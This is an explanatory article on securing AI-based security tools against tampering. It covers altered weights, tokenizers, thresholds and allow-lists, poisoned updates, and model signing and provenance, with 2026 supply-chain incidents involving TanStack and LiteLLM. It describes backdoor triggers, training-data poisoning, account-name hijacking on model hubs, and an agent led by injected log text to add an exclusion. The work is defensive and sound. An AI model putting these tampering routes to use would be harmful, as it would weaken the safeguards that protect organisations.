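# Securing AI-based security tools against tampering and insecure deployment

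## What an AI security tool is and where it can be altered

An AI security tool is a product or component that uses a trained model to detect, block or investigate threats. Organisations run such tools on laptops, in front of mailboxes and, increasingly, around other AI systems. Like other software, the tool has files and settings, receives updates from a vendor and often includes a server that answers requests over a network. Anyone who can change the files, settings, updates or server can change what the tool lets through. Attackers have already reached customers through the update channel of the antivirus product eScan and through a release of guardrails-ai, an open-source library of filters for language models.

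An AI security tool usually includes more than a model. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of malware built from VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through about 70 antivirus products. Those products combine machine learning with file signatures (patterns that match known threats) and heuristics. An attacker may therefore be able to change a tool's verdict without altering its model.

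### Five kinds of tool

An endpoint malware classifier runs on the computer it protects and checks files there for malware. One example, Elastic Defend, has several parts that Elastic updates on different schedules. According to an answer in Elastic's user forum (*How often does Elastic Defend integration auto update signatures*), the company updates its malware models monthly and its behavioural rules twice a month, and releases lists of exceptions on most weekdays. Some products also divide the work between the computer and a remote service. Microsoft Defender Antivirus runs small models on the device that return a verdict within milliseconds, and sends metadata or the file itself to the cloud when it encounters something unknown.

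A mail filter does the same job for messages. Gmail's spam classifier is probably the one that most readers have used.

The other three kinds emerged with language models. A guardrail model checks what users send to a language model, what the language model returns, or both. Meta's Llama Guard is a guardrail model that organisations can download and run themselves. An AI gateway is a server that relays requests to several model providers, holds their keys and often filters the traffic. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. The third kind is an AI agent that triages alerts or reviews code. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, for example, sorts the suspicious emails that employees report into real attacks and false alarms. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a monitoring agent that would analyse network logs,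 detect anomalies and start countermeasures on its own. Such an agent can be altered in more places than a classifier can, because its instructions and its connections to other systems also affect what it does.

### One message through a classifier

The example firm, an invented company, uses a classifier to screen 1,000,000 emails a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. The classifier blocks 950 of the malicious messages and misses 50. It also blocks 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Slightly more than half of the 1,949 messages it blocks each day are therefore harmless, even though it lets through 99.9% of harmless mail.

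The firm receives a message with a false invoice and a link to a page that imitates a bank's login screen. A parser splits the message into sender, text, links and attachments. Tools limit what they inspect at this stage, usually for speed. By default, Elastic Defend checks files for malware only up to 75 MiB (78,643,200 bytes), and on Linux it raises no malware alerts for file systems it does not monitor. If someone lowers such a limit or adds an exclusion, some traffic skips inspection.

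A tokenizer then converts the text into numbers by cutting it into pieces and looking up each piece in a vocabulary file. Other classifiers use feature extraction, computing a fixed set of measurements such as the number of links. Malware classifiers treat files similarly. In the format that Joyce and colleagues published, a Windows program becomes a list of 2,568 numbers that cover its size, byte statistics, matches for 76 text patterns and many other properties.

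This preparation strongly affects the verdict. Google (2023) replaced only the component of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers, and reported a 38% better detection rate and 19.4% fewer false positives. Those are the company's own figures for a deliberate improvement, but a harmful change to the same component could presumably make verdicts much worse. Smith and Ingram give the example of a compromised library that truncates text. If such a library cut the invoice message after its first two lines, the link would never reach the model.

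The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, come next. The inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests, combines the weights with the input and returns a score, such as 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who can write to the model file can swap in another model. They can also plant a backdoor without changing the model's ordinary behaviour. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, states in its glossary that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's performance would drop and users would grow suspicious.

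The small files stored with the weights need the same protection. For example, a label file records which output means "malicious". Swapping the two labels would reverse every verdict, but someone would report the problem within minutes because the firm would be quarantining nearly all its harmless mail.

The tool decides whether to block a message by comparing its score with a threshold set by the firm. If the threshold is 0.90, the tool blocks any message that scores at least that much, including the invoice message. A threshold of 0.98 would let the invoice message through, even if the model had not been altered. Elastic Defend offers three thresholds, conservative, normal and aggressive, and Elastic warns that changing the threshold takes the error rates outside the range for which it optimised the model.

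The firm also keeps an allow-list of senders whose mail it delivers whatever the score. It has good reason to, since it blocks 999 harmless messages every day. Malware tools also need a way to handle false positives. Elastic supplements its model with lists of known file hashes, ranging from malicious to benign, and by default Elastic Defend on Windows and macOS also checks a cloud service for known false positives before it raises a malware alert. But because a single allow-list entry overrides any score, if the attacker's domain is on the list, the firm delivers the invoice message despite its score of 0.97.

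The last step is the action, which at the firm means quarantine. If someone changes "quarantine" to "log only", the score, the threshold and the record of the detection remain correct, but the message reaches an employee's inbox.

The action also needs a rule for when no verdict arrives. A tool that fails open then lets traffic through, while one that fails closed blocks it. The choice comes up wherever a decision waits for a remote answer. Microsoft, for example, describes suspicious files that cannot run until a cloud model replies. If the example firm's mail arrives evenly through the day, about 41,700 messages arrive during an hour without the classifier, 42 of them malicious. Failing open would deliver all 42, instead of the two that the working classifier would have missed. Failing closed would hold up all 41,700 messages to stop those 42. If the firm has chosen to fail open, an attacker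 who can crash the server therefore has some control over the verdict too.

Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, write the core of this path in symbols for malware detectors, and their notation carries over to mail. Let $z$ be the message, $\phi$ the step that turns it into numbers, $f$ the model and $\theta$ the threshold. If $A$ is the set of messages that the allow-list exempts, the firm blocks $z$ when

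$$f(\phi(z)) \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad z \notin A.$$

Every symbol except $z$ stands for something that the firm or its vendor stores and can change. The update channel can change nearly all of these things at once. It consists of everything that carries new code, models, rules or settings from a vendor's build system to the installed tool. Elastic Defend checks for new protection updates every hour by default. When a fault threatened to crash the product on Windows in February 2025, Elastic sent an update that internet-connected installations received without any action by their users. Customers want updates to arrive this way, but an attacker who controlled the channel could send malicious changes to the same installations, also without any action by their users.

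### Tampering, evasion and theft

Evasion means disguising an input so that an unaltered tool misjudges it. The attacker changes only $z$. Tampering means changing the tool itself (its files, updates, server or settings) so that it no longer does what its owner expects. The attacker may change $\phi$, $f$, $\theta$, $A$ or the action. In model theft, the attacker copies $f$ without changing the input or the tool.

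NIST similarly classifies attacks by what the attacker must control. Evasion requires control of the inputs, and poisoning a model directly requires control of its parameters. Attackers can also alter a model through the source code of the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses. Model extraction, which means working out details of a model from its answers, requires only permission to send queries. Stealing a model can also help with evasion, because an attacker who knows the parameters can mount stronger attacks than one who has to guess.

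Some attacks fit more than one of these categories. To use a backdoor, an attacker must first install it by tampering and then trigger it with a specially prepared input. An attacker can also poison the training data without touching the installed tool, which later receives the altered weights in a regular update. According to NIST, the first poisoning attacks targeted security products, starting with the automatic generation of worm signatures in 2006 and spam classification in 2008.

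Evasion and tampering need different remedies. Training a model on disguised messages may help against evasion, but it does nothing about an extra line in the allow-list. Checking that the model file is unchanged would catch altered weights but not a well-disguised message.

Research has paid far more attention to the mathematics of fooling models than to plain interference with them. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to the traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, argue that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical kind. Their claim has a major condition, that the attacker already has access, and it rests on an earlier paper rather than on a new measurement. But a dishonest administrator already has that access, and so does anyone who has broken into a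 vendor's build server.

### Why an altered security tool does more harm

An altered security tool is usually more dangerous than an altered spreadsheet program, most obviously because of its privileges. Elastic Defend, for example, works through a kernel driver on Windows and a system extension on macOS, and Elastic warns that most features break without that connection. The product can quarantine files and cut a computer off from the network. It can also undo recent changes to the file system after an attack, but Elastic leaves this feature off by default because it can permanently destroy data. An attacker who controls such a program doesn't need further access to the machine.

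Security tools also handle secrets in normal use. A mail filter processes every message, including password resets and contracts. An AI gateway holds the keys to the firm's accounts with model providers, and its traffic contains whatever employees paste into their prompts. Many endpoint tools routinely upload data to their vendor's cloud, so an extra upload by an altered tool may not look strange.

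Other systems and people act on the tool's verdict without repeating its analysis. The example firm's mail server delivers the messages that the classifier passes. If an AI agent closes an alert as harmless, an analyst will probably never open it.

A missed detection raises no error, and this matters most for the rest of the subject. If an altered payroll program underpays someone, that person complains, but when a classifier passes a malicious message, the system records a normal delivery. If someone altered the example firm's tool to let through 10 more malicious messages a day, the daily count of blocked messages would fall from 1,949 to 1,939, or by about half a percent, and normal variation in mail traffic would hide that change. A rise in false positives is easier to notice. Smith and Ingram list floods of false positives among the aims of attackers, and if the firm's false alarm rate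 rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the tool would block 9,990 harmless messages a day. The danger is that an annoyed administrator then makes the filter less sensitive.

An attacker with enough access to alter a security tool on a single computer could often do plenty of damage without altering it. Tampering with the tool matters much more at a vendor's update server or on a settings page that controls ten thousand machines, because one change there spreads to every installation and also weakens the tool that should have reported it.

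### Checking that a file is the right one

Explaining several safeguards requires a few terms from ordinary software security. These terms apply to models because "Models are software", as *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) puts it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that guidance with six other agencies.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the bytes of a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one byte produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Comparing a file's hash with one recorded earlier can therefore reveal tampering, but an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash will pass the check. For this reason, NSA recommends archiving an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof place and keeping the hashes or the encryption keys in a separate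 vault.

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved exactly these bytes. The vendor signs with a private key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature does not make the content safe, because an attacker may have altered the build before the vendor signed it. The check can also fail on the customer's side. Elastic Defend has one setting for the address it fetches protection updates from and another for the public key that verifies them, so someone who can edit both can make it accept updates from a different source.

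A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file. It helps against a poisoned build because a customer can refuse a file that did not come from the expected source and build process. It does not help if the source itself was bad.

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, identified by its hash, so that it cannot change unnoticed. Elastic's *Configure updates for protection artifacts* describes a similar option for Elastic Defend, which lets customers turn off automatic updates and freeze its malware models, rules and exceptions at a chosen date, for instance to test new ones first. Freezing has an unusual drawback for a security tool, because malware keeps changing and a frozen classifier misses more of it every month.

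## Listing the parts and who can change them

Hashes and signatures protect only the files that someone remembers to check, so securing an AI security tool starts with a list of its parts. The list should include what each part is, who can write to it, what loads it, and what would reveal a change to it. A spreadsheet is enough for a single tool.

The easiest way to find the parts is to follow one input, like the false invoice above, through the tool and note every file, setting and service that affects the result. A second pass traces each part back to the machine that built it and the server that delivered it. Vendor diagrams tend to leave parts out, so an administrator should compare the list with the running system, for instance by recording which files the tool opens when it starts and which network addresses it contacts.

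More people can usually change a part than its official owners. The example firm may believe that only one mail administrator can edit the allow-list, when the whole help desk and a script that imports suppliers' addresses can edit it too. The list of parts should also record whether one person can make a change alone. For model weights, NSA recommends limiting access to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that a single dishonest administrator cannot replace the weights.

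The third question matters because the program that loads a part determines what an attacker gains by altering it. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model*, a model file can contain malware that runs when a program loads the model. (MITRE is a US non-profit research organisation, and D3FEND is its catalogue of defences.) If the inference server and a developer's test script load the same file, the malware runs on both machines.

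A person who changes a part should not be able to tamper with whatever would reveal the change. Red Canary, a security company, notes that attackers often target the tools that give defenders visibility, and that detecting a disabled tool can mean looking for what is missing. A second machine that compares hashes is therefore better evidence than the tool's own log. For some parts on the list, nothing would reveal a change, and the firm needs a new check for those.

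To help fill in the list, customers can ask the developer for a threat model, as official guidance tells them to. NSA also advises keeping models, settings, data and tests in a version control system, which records every change and who made it.

### Parts that people leave out

Most teams will list the weights and the program that runs them, but they are more likely to forget the tokenizer, because it comes in the same folder as the weights and people rarely edit it. Prompt templates, the fixed text a tool puts around each input to a language model, are just as easy to miss. A guardrail model's template may list what it should block, so deleting one line could end the checks for a whole category without changing the weights.

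Allow-lists often belong to a different team from the one that runs the model. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against ordinary computer systems. Its *Detection of Defense Impairment through Disabled or Modified Tools across OS Platforms* (2025) includes tampering with exclusion lists and an abnormal absence of expected data from a tool among the behaviour that defenders should look for.

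A logging back end is the server that collects and stores a tool's records. People probably leave it off the list of parts because it never affects a verdict, but it holds much of the evidence that someone has changed another part. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* includes redirecting logs and interfering with the systems that forward them.

The scanners in the build pipeline, which check code and packages for known flaws before a release, also belong on the list. They often have access to the pipeline's passwords and keys, and attackers have already compromised Trivy, a widely used scanner.

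### Six positions an attacker can hold

The job titles or accounts listed in the "who can write to it" column cover only the people who are supposed to have access. The firm should also ask what an attacker could change from each of six positions.

The upstream publisher makes the model, library or dataset that the vendor uses to build the tool, and can alter files before anyone signs them. An attacker can become an upstream publisher without breaking into an established company. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Models* describes attackers who upload a poisoned variant of an existing open-source model to a public registry. Companies that label training data for others can also change what the model learns by changing the labels.

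A distribution server delivers the publisher's files to customers. An attacker who controls it can swap the files, but a customer who checks signatures should detect this. The attacker could still withhold new releases or offer an old one whose signature remains valid.

An outsider who can reach the API should only be able to send requests. They can do much more if the API accepts changes to settings without a login, or if the server has a vulnerability. Security products contain programming errors like other software, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* covers attackers who use those errors to weaken or disable the product.

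Malware with administrator rights on an infected endpoint can do most of what the computer's owner can. It can stop services, edit configuration files and prevent updates, all of which appear in MITRE D3FEND's *Disable or Modify Tools*. The damage normally stays on that computer unless it is used to manage the others.

An insider already has a working account, and a harmful change from that account looks like routine administration. An outsider who steals an administrator's password has nearly the same advantages.

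The last group that can change the tool is the people who write content it reads or learns from. Sending an email does not normally change the filter that reads it, but the vendor may later train on that email. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* explains that an attacker can use training data to plant a backdoor. AI agents give attackers a quicker way to change the tool, because an attacker's text in a log may lead an agent with permission to edit settings to add an exclusion.

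### Bills of materials for AI

A vendor can supply part of the inventory as a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM) covers programs and libraries, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two most common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which can describe services, hardware and machine learning models as well as software.

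A sample entry from CycloneDX describes version 2.0 of a fictional text-to-speech model. It lists the publisher and, under "pedigree", the older model on which the new one is based. If researchers later found a backdoor in the older model, a customer could search for its name to find the products derived from it. A model entry should also include a model card, which typically covers training parameters, datasets and performance.

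SPDX divides similar information into profiles. One covers a model's architecture, training data and dependencies, and another covers the sources and processing of datasets. A build profile documents part of the pipeline that produced the tool by recording the build's parameters, its start and end times, and a hash of its configuration.

Neither format specifies how much a vendor should disclose. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published about 50 suggested elements, including the hash of each model and the flow of data between components. These add to the general elements for any SBOM, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners updated in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The G7 elements are voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that a list of "minimum elements" can hardly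 serve as a minimum if nobody has to follow it. They also argue that some entries, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They favour AI bills of materials but want a shorter list that vendors could adopt now.

The G7 elements cover who produced a model but have no field for who can change the installed copy, which is the most important omission for an inventory meant to protect against tampering. They include "access controls" only as an example of a security control that a producer might describe, and the tokenizer only as an example under input preprocessing. The element for hashes refers to "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a vendor could apparently hash the weights alone and leave the companion files unhashed.

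A vendor also cannot list what the customer adds later. The example firm's threshold and allow-list exist only at the firm. CycloneDX can represent configurations as components, so the firm could add them itself, but the entry would be out of date as soon as someone changed either setting. Friedman and Leiserson concede more generally that a bill of materials shows what a system consists of but cannot capture its state at a particular moment.

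Even the fields that exist are often empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found that bills of materials generated from public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had all of the required structure but only limited AI-specific documentation. A file can therefore pass a format check and still contain little information about the model. Large commercial developers also treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson propose recording each gap as a "known unknown", and the firm can do the same in its own spreadsheet.

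The firm would copy the vendor's entries into the first column and fill in the other three itself. It should also check at what stage of the product's life the vendor made the list (the G7 elements include this as "generation context"). A list made from source code before the build would not show a file that an attacker inserted during the build.

### Finding attacks with MITRE ATLAS

Once the parts are listed, someone has to work out how an attacker could alter them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists attacks that one person might not think of. It draws on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. It follows the structure of ATT&CK, in which tactics are an attacker's goals and techniques are the ways of reaching them.

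For each technique in the catalogue, the firm can ask which row of the inventory it would affect, and from which position. For example, MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, which reproduces the ATLAS definition, lists hardware, data, AI software and the model as possible routes. An inventory with no row for data therefore has a gap. Some definitions also suggest which checks would fail. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model*, altered weights may affect only targeted categories, so a test of average accuracy could miss the change.

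ATLAS grows quickly. Version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A later, undated count by EC-Council, a training organisation, gives 170 techniques, presumably including sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates every month, so an inventory should note which version its author used. Cunningham and Dotter also describe filtering techniques by maturity, meaning the strength of the evidence that they work. A technique graded "feasible", for instance, has worked in research. A small firm can reasonably start with techniques that have stronger evidence.

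The firm needs ATT&CK as well as ATLAS, because ATLAS concentrates on what is specific to AI. Adding a domain to an allow-list or cutting off a log server is an ordinary technique, which belongs in ATT&CK. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) shows 227 techniques for enterprise systems in the October 2026 release, but the firm can begin with those under MITRE ATT&CK's *Defense Impairment*, the tactic that covers direct interference with security tools. The firm must also work out which files each AI technique involves, because D3FEND's place for that information is still empty for the ATLAS techniques above.

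Mapping attacks this way can also show where several depend on the same step. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The equivalent in an inventory is an account or server that appears in many rows.

### The example firm's inventory

Suppose the example firm runs its classifier on one server. The vendor trains the model partly on misjudged messages that customers send back, and delivers new versions through a download server. The firm packages these versions in a build pipeline that includes a scanner. Administrators can edit the threshold, the action and the allow-list through the tool's API, which requires a login. The mail system also adds a sender to the allow-list once five employees have marked that sender's messages as harmless.

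The firm runs four checks. Every week, another machine compares the hashes of the installed files with recorded ones. An administrator reviews the settings every month and the allow-list every three months, and an alarm sounds if the log server receives nothing for an hour.

The table ranks eight parts by the number of positions from which an attacker could alter them. If two parts tie, the one whose alteration could stay hidden longer or do more harm comes first. "Local administrator" means an attacker with administrator rights on the classifier's server.

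| Part | Positions that can alter it | What a change could do | How long it could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 5: publisher, distribution server, local administrator, insider, content author | Let through every message that contains a trigger | A week if altered at the firm, months if altered before release |
| Inference server | 5: publisher, distribution server, outsider at the API, local administrator, insider | Return false scores or copy mail to the attacker | A week if altered at the firm, months if altered before release |
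| Tokenizer and label file | 4: publisher, distribution server, local administrator, insider | Hide part of a message from the model, or reverse its verdicts | Minutes for reversed labels, months for a subtle change before release |
| Allow-list | 4: outsider at the API, local administrator, insider, content author | Deliver everything from the attacker's domain | Up to three months |
| Build scanner | 3: publisher, distribution server, insider | Steal the pipeline's keys or approve a bad build | Months |
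| Threshold and action | 3: outsider at the API, local administrator, insider | Deliver messages that the model scored as malicious | Up to a month |
| Update address and public key | 2: local administrator, insider | Make the tool accept the attacker's updates | Up to a month |
| Log forwarding | 2: local administrator, insider | Hide the evidence of other changes | An hour if the logs stop, much longer if only some are missing |

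The firm can check some of these entries, for example by trying to edit the allow-list from each type of account. It reviews the allow-list every 90 days, so a domain that an attacker adds at a random time would stay there for 45 days on average and 90 days at most, provided the reviewer recognises it as wrong. That is doubtful if the domain looks like a supplier's. The weekly hash check would find weights that someone altered on the server, but it would miss weights that an attacker poisoned before release, because the firm recorded its hashes from the poisoned files.

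The rest is judgement. "Months" in the table is a guess at how long a vendor or researcher would take to discover the problem. Counting positions treats a compromised vendor and a dishonest employee as equally likely, and counts "insider" once whether two people or forty have access.

The ranking also places the update address and public key too low. They are seventh, but an attacker who changes both can replace the weights, the tokenizer and the inference server at the next update. The address and key belong at the top, along with anything else that controls several other parts.

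Even a rough count helps in choosing what to fix. If the firm stopped adding senders to the allow-list automatically and removed list editing from the API, two positions could alter the list instead of four.

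## Checking where a model file came from

The example firm's weekly hash check cannot show whether the firm originally installed the right files. The firm has to check that when it downloads them, and the sensible order is repository and owner, revision, hash, signature, then provenance attestation. The firm can check the repository, revision and hash of almost any download by itself, but a signature or an attestation exists only if the publisher made one.

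In two 2026 attacks, malicious software passed the checks that are supposed to be hardest to bypass. Both attacks involved ordinary software packages rather than models, but the same tools can sign models, and every AI security tool also contains ordinary packages.

### The repository and its owner

A model's name on Hugging Face gives the owner's account and then the model, as in examplevendor/mail-classifier. The firm should check every character of the name against a source more reliable than a search result, such as the vendor's contract documents, because attackers register names that differ from the real one by a letter or a hyphen.

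A model downloaded under the correct name comes from whoever controls the account now, who may not be the original owner. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Hugging Face. When an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model under the same path. Programs that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement.

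If the owner deletes the account, downloads fail until someone takes the name, which gives users a warning. A transfer is more dangerous because downloads keep working, so users have no interruption to make them check the name in their code. Suppose one company buys another and moves the acquired company's models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones. If the buyer then deletes the old account, the redirection continues until an attacker registers the abandoned name. From then on, programs that request the old model get the attacker's model instead.

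Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. On both services, the researchers found models that customers could still deploy even though the owners had deleted their accounts. They registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them, and gained access to the environment that ran it. On Vertex AI, this was a dedicated container with limited scope. On Azure, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which could serve as a foothold in a customer's account. A model's presence in a large provider's catalogue is therefore weak evidence of who controls it.

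The same researchers found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could register. Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models without an owner and stops customers from deploying them. Hugging Face may have changed its rules since the tests, but the firm using the model doesn't need to rely on that if it also pins the model to a specific revision.

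### The revision and the hash

Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, so every saved state has a commit hash, an identifier that depends on its contents. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the newest version. If it requests a particular commit, it gets that state or an error. Requesting a particular commit prevents most attacks that reuse an account name, because an attacker who takes over the name cannot practically produce the old commit hash from different files.

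The pin has to be the full commit hash, because a branch name such as "main" points to a new commit after every upload, and a publisher can move a tag (a label attached to a version) to another commit. Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, have the same problem. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends pinning an image by its digest, a hash of its exact content, and advises against using the tag "latest" in production.

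Pinning a revision fixes which version the firm requests, but the firm still depends on the hub to send the right files. The firm should therefore compute a SHA-256 hash of each file when it arrives and compare it with a hash the vendor sent through a separate channel, so that one attacker cannot easily replace both the file and the hash.

Recorded hashes are also useful after an intrusion at a hub, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. A customer who has hashes from before the intrusion can download the pinned files again and compare them to check whether the intruders altered a model. Without those records, the customer has to rely on the hub's investigation.

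If the version was already bad when the firm first approved it, the pin keeps the bad version in place.

For sensitive uses, Unit 42 suggests scanning and verifying the model, then copying it to storage that the customer controls. It also recommends searching code, including default settings and comments, for model names. A forgotten example script that fetches a model by name can bypass these precautions.

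### Signing a whole model directory

With hashes alone, the firm needs a new set from the vendor for every release. A signature makes this easier because the firm only needs to know in advance who should have signed.

A model consists of many files, so the model-signing specification of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, covers the whole directory. Suppose the firm's vendor wants to sign a directory containing weights, a tokenizer, a label file and a configuration file:

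1. The signing tool computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes with the file names in a manifest.
2. It combines the hashes into one for the whole model.
3. It signs a statement that contains the combined hash and the manifest.
4. It saves the result as a separate signature file, so programs can load the model as before.

With SHA-256, the combined hash is

$$H = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n),$$

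where $h_i$ is the hash of the $i$-th file in a fixed order and $\|$ means joining the values end to end. If someone swaps the two labels in the label file, its hash changes, and so does $H$. The signature therefore covers the companion files, which the G7's element for hashes may leave out.

The vendor can sign with its own private key, but then it has to protect that key for years. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids this through "keyless" signing, which uses a temporary key. The signing program proves its identity through an existing login, such as a Google account for a person or GitHub for an automated release process. It then creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate that ties the key to the identity and expires within minutes. The program signs the model, records the signature in a public log and deletes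 the private key.

The certificate is valid for only a few minutes, so a customer who checks the model a year later needs evidence that it was signed in that time. The log entry provides that evidence, and the log's structure would expose any attempt to remove or rewrite it. A vendor can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't expect.

To verify the model, the firm's tool checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It compares the signer's identity with the one the firm expects, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It should reject the model if any file is missing, altered or not listed in the manifest, since the program that loads the model might also load an unlisted file.

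The identity check is easy to get wrong. Anyone can obtain a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature means very little unless the verifier checks it against a specific expected signer. LiteLLM publishes the exact identity to expect for its own images, which is one release workflow (the script that builds and publishes a version) on the main branch of one repository. It warns against looser patterns, which could accept a signature from another workflow or branch.

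A signature also stops matching after any change to the file, even a legitimate one. A vendor that trains an open model further, or converts its weights to a smaller format, has to check the original signature first and then sign the result itself. The firm would see only the vendor's signature and would have to ask about the original model.

It is unclear how common signed models had become by late 2026. NVIDIA said in 2025 that it was signing the models in its own catalogue. On Hugging Face, a publisher can upload a signature file beside the weights, but the customer will probably have to verify it separately. The firm will probably have to ask each vendor whether its models are signed, and should not expect them to be.

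Signed container images are easier to find than signed model files, and if a vendor ships its model inside a signed image, the signature covers the model too. LiteLLM has signed every image it publishes on GitHub's registry since version 1.83.0. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, customers can install a controller that blocks images without the right signature. According to LiteLLM, Google's Binary Authorization cannot check keyless signatures, and Amazon's cloud has no built-in way to check them at deployment, so Amazon's customers have to verify images in their own release pipeline.

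### How much a provenance attestation adds

A provenance attestation identifies the signer and also records the source repository, the build process and usually the exact commit. If a thief signed a malicious version with the vendor's stolen key but built it on a laptop, a customer who required an attestation from the vendor's build service would reject it.

An attestation's strength depends on how hard it is to forge. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades this in three levels for builds. At level 1, a record of the build exists, but whoever ran the build could have written anything in it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys inaccessible to build steps, so that a malicious step cannot write its own attestation.

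All three levels concern the record and the build service, and none requires the source code or build instructions to be harmless. SLSA has a separate track for source code, and its top level requires review by two people.

Attestations are less informative for weights than for ordinary programs. A customer can sometimes rebuild a program from source and compare the result with the vendor's version, but a model's source includes its training data, which vendors rarely publish. Even with the data, repeating the training would cost too much and probably give slightly different weights. The attestation could record a dataset's hash, but the customer couldn't tell whether someone had poisoned the dataset.

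### The TanStack packages of May 2026

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026). Malicious versions of two packages on PyPI, the Python registry, followed. SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions in total, 401 of which appeared within five hours.

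The malware was a worm that searched for passwords and access tokens, including those for publishing packages. It used stolen GitHub tokens to add configuration files to its victims' repositories. These files would run the malware when a developer later opened the project in certain coding tools.

The best-known victim was TanStack, a family of libraries for building web pages. Patch Day Alert (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, all with valid attestations. Sigstore had issued the certificates to TanStack's real release workflow, and the attestations recorded a build on the main branch of the project's repository, TanStack/router. The attestations were accurate, but the attacker's code was running inside that build.

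devtake, a small technology site, puts the attestations at SLSA build level 3. That level prevents a malicious build step from forging the record, but this attacker had no need to forge anything. The security company CybelAngel, in CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), calls it the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

The alteration was also hard to spot by reading. SafeDep compared a clean version of TanStack's React router with a malicious one and found a new optional dependency that pointed to a commit under TanStack's own GitHub address, so a reviewer looking for unfamiliar addresses would have found none. SafeDep took the commit as evidence that the attacker could write to the repository. That may be right, but GitHub can also show a commit from someone else's copy of a repository under the original's address.

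Outsiders noticed the attack first. About 20 minutes after the packages appeared, a researcher at StepSecurity posted a full technical description. Socket, another security company, telephoned the maintainers around the same time. TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases. Devtake quotes the project as writing afterwards, "We need monitoring on our own publishes."

The same campaign included packages that a provenance check could have stopped. The attacker published version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package of the AI company Mistral, without running the project's release workflow, and SafeDep found no such version in Mistral's repository. The malicious guardrails-ai 0.10.1 also bypassed its project's release workflow. A customer who required an attestation from the real workflow would have rejected both packages, but this policy works only if the project's genuine releases carry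 attestations.

### LiteLLM 1.107.0

LiteLLM escaped the May attack because its gateway calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the mistralai package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. But the project had already been compromised in March and had rebuilt its release process as a result. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, by chief executive Krrish Dholakia, describes the new process, which kept releases in a separate repository and used no long-lived passwords for publishing on PyPI. The project also began to sign its container images. Only an account tied to one particular laptop in the office could publish a release, according to *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator.

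On 21 October 2026 this process released malware. The company first suspected that the attacker had taken access tokens from an internal server's logs, but LiteLLM (2026) later said that parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete and that its 23 October analysis was the authoritative version. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes that analysis in some detail.

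The incident began on 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM's experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The platform also held a GitHub token so that it could propose code changes. This was the personal token of the organisation's owner, rather than one limited to that purpose.

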